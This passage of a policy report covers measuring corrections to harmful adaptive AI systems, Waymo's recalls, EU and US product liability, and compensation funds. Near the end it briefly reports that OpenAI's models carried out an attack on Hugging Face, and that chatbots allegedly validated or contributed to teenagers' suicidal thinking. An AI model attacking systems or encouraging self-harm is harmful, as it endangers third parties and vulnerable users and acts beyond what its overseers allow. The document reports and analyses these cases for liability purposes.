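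The hiring tool has a similar problem. Retraining it on recent decisions would teach it again whatever it picked up from recruiters. Its provider would do better to retrain it on the blind reviews by experienced recruiters, although there are far fewer reviews than decisions.

### Checking the result

A provider that acts without diagnosing the cause of a harm has no explanation of why its correction should work, so it has to measure whether the harm falls. Before making the change, it should write down how large a fall it expects and by when, because otherwise it could count almost any improvement as success. For the hiring tool, it might predict that wrongful rejections will drop from 12% to 10% within a month.

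Some improvement is likely even if the correction does nothing, because providers tend to act after an unusually bad month. Take the system that caused 32 serious harms in a month instead of its usual 20. If the extra 12 were due to chance, the next month's total would probably be about 20 again, and a useless correction would seem to have cut harm by more than a third.

A comparison group avoids this mistake. For the hiring tool, no applicant has to be subjected to the old, harmful version. Employers can use the corrected version while the provider runs the old one alongside it, as it would a frozen copy. If reviewers then find that the old version would have wrongly rejected 12% and the new one wrongly rejects 10%, the correction has worked.

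This is harder with a chatbot, since each reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose the share of conversations about self-harm that contain a harmful reply has risen from 5% to 7%, and the provider hopes to bring it back to 5%. The provider needs to review about 2,200 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of confirming the fall. Deliberately keeping some users on the worse version to collect them would be hard to defend, but releases usually take time anyway. If the provider picks at random who receives the correction first, the people still waiting form a comparison group, and nobody waits longer than they otherwise would. The provider can also stop the release early if the correction makes things worse.

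A correction can reduce harm on average while increasing it for one group. Suppose the corrected hiring tool lowers the rate of wrongful rejections from 12% to 10% overall, but raises it from 12% to 18% among applicants over 50, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate still falls because the rate for everyone else drops to 9.1%. With 100,000 qualified applicants a year, the tool would wrongly reject 600 more people over 50. The provider should therefore list beforehand the groups for which harm must not rise, and check each one separately.

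### School buses and a second way to fail

Waymo's school bus recall shows why a provider should keep counting harm even after it has found a cause. Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how its software predicts the behaviour of other road users. The new software came into wide use in mid-September 2025.

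Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events traced the behaviour to the software change. The company updated its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and also wanted a restriction, asking Waymo not to drive while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had complied. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service around schools because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

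*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. One of the later ones, on 12 January, happened differently. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did poorly too. But the human check, which should have caught the software's mistakes, overrode the car's correct decision to stop.

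In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This is weak evidence about the rate, because the faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks before the update was complete, and perhaps 36 school weeks have passed since. If 40 of every 100 incidents came before and 60 after, the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to fewer than 2, even without allowing for growth in driving.

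Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. The dispute would be easier to settle if Waymo and NHTSA had agreed in November 2025 on an acceptable number of passings per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses.

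Even if Waymo diagnosed the September problem correctly and repaired it completely, children would still be at risk from every other way a car can pass a bus. A provider that checks only whether it removed the cause it found will miss these other risks.

### Deciding when to lift a restriction

Waymo's corrections to its freeway driving went worse. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company limited freeway driving, made some changes and then lifted the limits. The table shows what happened next, based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), press reports and Waymo's later recall, as described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

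| Correction | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| April: limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures | On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May and June: limits until Waymo had found and addressed the causes, then new software, with freeway driving resuming from 25 June | At least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
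| 6 November: another software update | Within days, three more cars entered closed lanes |

Waymo apparently could not roll back to an earlier version, since the June recall covered systems going back to March 2022. The restrictions needed little diagnosis and would have prevented new incidents for as long as they kept cars off the freeways, even if Waymo never learned the cause. But incidents recurred each time Waymo lifted the restrictions, including after it had identified causes and written software to address them, so knowing a cause was not enough to keep the harm from returning.

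On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also limited freeway driving in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a further recall of more than 4,400 cars.

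A restriction like this needs a review date so that it is neither kept nor dropped through inattention. But a date alone can mislead. The incidents in the November recall began more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none in between, reviewers in September would have approved the June software. It would be better to also require a minimum number of encounters with closed lanes, which can be calculated using the rule of three.

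Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order also bars it from testing on those freeways, which makes that evidence hard to collect. Waymo could test in simulations, on closed tracks and, with a human at the wheel, on freeways in other states, then ask California to admit a few supervised cars before the rest. Meanwhile, its taxis continue to run on ordinary streets, where they meet more pedestrians and school buses. Anyone judging the ban should count injuries per trip on those streets as well as incidents on the freeway.

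## Compensating victims when no defect can be shown

Barring a car from the freeway protects future passengers but does not compensate people the car has already hurt. They usually have to claim under liability law, which requires more proof than a regulator needs. In the Wheels case, for example, the court let the government rely on a count of broken wheels partly because nobody was claiming damages.

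*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will replace the EU's main law on such claims for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products will remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer (here called the provider) liable without proof of fault. Victims still have to prove a defect, but they don't have to identify a faulty part.

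### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A victim therefore has to show that a system was too dangerous, but does not have to show why.

Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Recitals do not bind courts, but this one weakens the argument that a provider could not have known what its system would learn.

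Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a provider that runs a system on its own servers is responsible for defects that develop after release.

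The directive also lets courts presume some of what a victim would otherwise have to prove. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use |
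| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and the victim shows that what is to be presumed is likely |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. A robot arm that suddenly strikes a worker might qualify, but a small rise in a system's error rate would not. The last presumption suits adaptive systems better because the recitals list machine learning among the sources of difficulty, and a victim need not explain how the system works. However, the directive does not define "likely".

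The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Applicants rejected by the hiring tool could not claim under it for lost job opportunities, even if they proved a defect. Patient A could not claim under it merely because the assistant revealed her diabetes to someone else, though data protection law gives her a separate route to compensation.

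### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive itself.

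National laws will also differ, and the most important difference for emergent harm may be the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland's draft omits this defence, while Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" threshold more mildly, which could make the presumption easier to use there. Since the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold, courts may have to decide whether the milder wording is valid.

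### The pacemakers nobody tested

Two rulings on the 1985 directive had already made defects easier to prove. The first was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH przeciwko AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015). In 2005, a pacemaker supplier told doctors that a sealing component could fail over time and drain the battery without warning, and advised them to consider replacing the devices. Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers, and the old ones were destroyed without being tested. The patients' health insurer sued for its costs.

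The supplier argued that nobody had shown that the two pacemakers were defective. The insurer had expert evidence that the model was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to fail early, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*. The Court ruled that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court can treat every product in that group or series as defective. The manufacturer also had to pay for the replacement surgery.

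The ruling helps when the product no longer exists, but it has limits. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, stresses that it covers only products that the public can expect to meet a high standard of safety because of their nature, vulnerable users and potential for harm. A hospital alarm might qualify, but a coding assistant probably would not. The new directive's recitals also describe the rule more narrowly than the Court did, referring to a series in which a product has "already" been proven defective.

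With an adaptive system, a court would also have to decide what counts as a series. All hospitals running the same version on the same day clearly have the same product. But if the provider retrains the system every week and the court treats each version as a separate series, it would have only a week's evidence about each. It would make more sense to group versions produced by the same update rule, unless the provider can show that a particular version behaved differently.

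### A vaccine and an unexplained illness

The second ruling concerned causation. A Frenchman, Mr W, received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He developed symptoms that August, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued the manufacturer, although medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease.

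In *N. W, L. W, C. W contre Sanofi Pasteur MSD SNC* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts can accept circumstantial evidence that is, in the words of its English press release, "serious, specific and consistent", because requiring scientific certainty would make some claims impossible. The evidence might include a short time between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar cases. But a defect in the vaccine must be the most plausible explanation, and a country can't require courts to find causation automatically whenever certain facts are present.

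The Court did not find that the vaccine caused Mr W's illness, and some of the evidence was weak. The Paris appeal court had noted that 92–95% of people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it. Even if every vaccine-caused case lacked such a history, the absence of one would raise the odds that the vaccine was responsible by less than a tenth. French courts had also reached opposite conclusions on very similar facts. A commentary co-written by Eccleston-Turner argues that the Court distorted scientific knowledge and may have encouraged distrust of vaccines.

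The same types of evidence could be stronger for an AI system. If harm begins soon after an update, stops after a rollback and appears in many places at once, the update is a plausible cause even if nobody can explain how it did the damage.

### Duties after sale in America and Germany

In American law, Section 3 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* similarly lets a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes were not solely responsible. If a new plane breaks up in flight, the victims' families don't have to show which part failed. But the inferred defect must have existed at the time of sale, and some states are stricter, as the Texas ruling on Ledesma's pickup shows.

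Section 10 offers a route that does not require a defect at the time of sale. A seller can be liable for failing to warn people later if a reasonable seller would have done so. This depends on whether:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them

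The provider of an online system can often meet the middle two conditions easily, because it knows its customers and can message them all in minutes. Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. It makes a seller liable only if the government has specifically ordered a recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller has begun one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly.

German courts go further than Section 10 by requiring manufacturers to look for danger. They developed this duty of product observation from the general rule on negligence in the civil code. A manufacturer must deal with complaints and also search for evidence of danger, for example in accident reports and technical journals. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle with an accessory from another company, the Federal Court of Justice extended the duty to dangers that arise when people combine products, which is useful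 for AI systems that depend on each other. A manufacturer that finds a danger must respond, but a warning may be enough. In a 2008 case about care beds, the same court held that the manufacturer did not have to pay to refit them.

### A claim about a version that no longer exists

Suppose that in January 2029 a German company starts selling a hospital alert system like the one described earlier, and retrains it every week without keeping old versions. In May 2029, Eva Lindner's condition worsens overnight in a Hamburg hospital. The system gives no warning, and she is left with brain damage. By the time she sues in February 2030, the company has retrained the system about 40 more times and no longer has the version in use that night. Across the 40 hospitals using the system, missed emergencies had risen from 50 to 70 a month by the time of her injury, but nobody knows why.

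The patient's injury is covered, and the provider can't argue that the problem arose after sale, because it controlled the updates. Even if a nurse also overlooked signs that the patient was getting worse, the provider would owe the same amount.

The defect is harder to prove. One missed emergency is unlikely to count as an obvious malfunction, because even a good system misses some. The directive does require courts to consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so, but Lindner's best evidence is the rise in missed emergencies from 50 to 70. A single week is too short to show that rise reliably. The system might have missed 16 emergencies in the week of her injury, when 11 or 12 were normal, but even at the normal rate, chance would produce 16 or more in about one week in eight. She therefore needs the court to consider the versions released over several months together.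 The court can order the provider to compile these figures from its records, because the recitals allow it to require new documents based on existing evidence.

She must also link the defect to her injury. Of the 70 patients whose emergencies the system missed that month, it would normally have missed 50 anyway. Without other evidence, the chance that the decline caused it to miss hers is 20 in 70, or 29%. The directive lets the court presume the link if the harm is typical of the defect, and an unnoticed emergency is typical of an alarm that misses too many. But the provider could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the 71% chance that the system would have missed her emergency anyway. It is unclear how courts will treat such figures.

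Population figures alone can show that a decline in a system's performance caused most of the cases of harm only if the decline more than doubled the rate of harm. The increase in *Boston Scientific* easily meets this condition. If a pacemaker's risk of early failure is 17 times the normal level, the excess risk accounts for 16 of every 17 failures, or 94%. The gradual declines typical of adaptive systems usually fall well short of doubling the rate.

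Individual records could settle the question. If the provider still has the original version, an expert can run Lindner's pulse, blood pressure and other readings through it. If that version would have warned the nurses in time, the later learning probably caused the missed alert. The version that failed her isn't needed for this test, as long as a log shows its inputs and that it gave no alert. The overall figures would still matter, because an update that missed Lindner but caught many more patients might have made the system safer.

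| Records that survive | Can she show a defect? | Can she show that it caused her injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Her readings and alert log, the overall figures and the original version | Probably | Yes, if the original version would have warned in time to prevent it |
| Only the overall figures | Probably | Only if the presumption survives the provider's 71% |
| Her readings and alert log and the original version, but no overall figures | Doubtful, because the update may have helped other patients | Yes, if she can first show a defect |
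| Only her ordinary hospital notes | Probably not | Probably not |

Without logs, her claim is likely to fail at the first step. The provider must disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If it kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, most of those from May were gone by November. Yet the directive gives victims three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking safety rules, which would create a presumption of a defect. But this product had logging, and the provider may have deleted the records lawfully.

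Lindner could argue that the Act required longer retention for a hospital alert system. She could also try to collect the missing figures from the 40 hospitals, but the directive's disclosure rules do not cover third parties. If she can show only that the system missed her emergency, she will struggle to show that a defect is likely.

Under German negligence law, the victim could also argue that a provider that never counted missed emergencies neglected its duty of observation. But she would still have to show that counting them would have prevented her injury, and without figures she can't show when the system's performance began to decline. An American claim for failure to warn would face the same difficulty.

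### What the American lawsuits have decided

American suits over chatbots have more surviving evidence than Lindner's, because the conversations are often available. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, alleging that the chatbot's design had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, which left both questions undecided.

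In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The company had separately acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgement matters for adaptive systems because a short test before release would miss such a decline, but it doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

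California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has already disclosed that its models carried out the attack, so the parties will probably dispute mainly whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were inadequate. Because the state brought the case, rather than an injured person, even a victory would not show how someone like Lindner could prove causation.

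### Whether liability punishes those who monitor

Companies might reasonably worry that monitoring creates evidence against them. The pacemaker supplier found the problem through its own quality checks and told doctors, and the Court relied on the supplier's advice when it held the manufacturer liable for the cost of surgery. In *Don't skip a beat*, Sanchez-Graells criticises this part of the ruling for tying liability to the manufacturer's recommendation. The Court suggested in the same judgment that costs might not be recoverable for a heart defibrillator whose manufacturer had advised only switching off a faulty feature. Section 11 of the Restatement creates a similar problem, because a company that starts a voluntary recall takes on a duty that a company doing nothing may avoid.

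Suppose the alert system's decline causes 20 extra missed emergencies a month. A provider that monitors the system corrects the problem after two months, when 40 patients have been affected. One that doesn't monitor lets it run for a year, affecting 240. If 30% of victims can win their claims with good records and 2% can without them, the first provider compensates 12 people and the second about five. The provider that monitors therefore pays more than twice as much, even though it caused a sixth of the harm.

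Not monitoring becomes the more expensive choice once more than 5% of the non-monitoring provider's victims win their claims. Several rules improve these victims' chances. The directive's development risk defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the provider knew, so a provider can't use it if ordinary monitoring would have revealed the defect. Courts can presume a defect if the provider withholds evidence or its product lacks required logging. Section 10 covers risks that a seller should have known about, and German law requires manufacturers to look for them.

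These penalties work only if victims can show that there was something to find, so the objection remains strong for small, diffuse harms. It would be considerably weaker if every provider had to record harms and exposure, and keep the figures at least until the deadline for victims to sue had passed. A court could then presume a defect if the figures were missing.

The law can also make it safer for providers to report and fix problems. According to the directive's recitals, a recall does not in itself create a presumption of a defect, and an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could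 prevent a provider's report from being used against it, while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs. Protecting the logs too would encourage reporting but deprive victims of evidence.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

A compensation fund could pay Lindner without requiring her to win a case. The directive allows countries to set up such funds, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages because no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent. But this provision refers to harm from defective products, so a fund for emergent harm would probably need its own legal basis.

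Some medical schemes compensate people without requiring proof of a defect. The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a tax on vaccine doses, has a table that lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a listed injury appears within that time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Sweden and Finland used drug-injury insurance schemes to compensate many of the young people who developed narcolepsy after receiving the Pandemrix vaccine, although it was unsettled how the vaccine might cause the condition.

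A fund could also pay each patient in proportion to the probability that the system's decline caused their loss. If each of the 70 patients lost €70,000, the decline caused €1.4 million of harm that month (20 × €70,000).

| Rule | Who receives money | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient must show that the decline was more likely than not the cause | Nobody, because each has a 29% chance | €0 |
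| The court presumes causation and the provider can't rebut it | All 70 receive €70,000 | €4.9 million |
| A fund pays in proportion to probability | All 70 receive €20,000 | €1.4 million |

Proportional payment holds the provider responsible for the right total but divides it inaccurately among the patients. The 20 patients harmed by the decline get less than a third of their losses, and the other 50 get money for injuries they would have suffered anyway. Still, it seems the fairest of the three options when nobody can tell the two groups apart. The same rule could give each of the hiring tool's 12,000 wrongly rejected applicants a sixth of the value of a lost opportunity, if the fund covered such losses and could identify the applicants.

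If a compensation fund charged every provider the same fee per patient, a provider wouldn't lower its fee by making its system safer. A fee that rises with each provider's measured rate of harm would give providers a financial reason to improve safety, but it would also tempt them to undercount. The hospitals or an independent body should therefore count the harm, and a provider without reliable figures should pay the highest fee.
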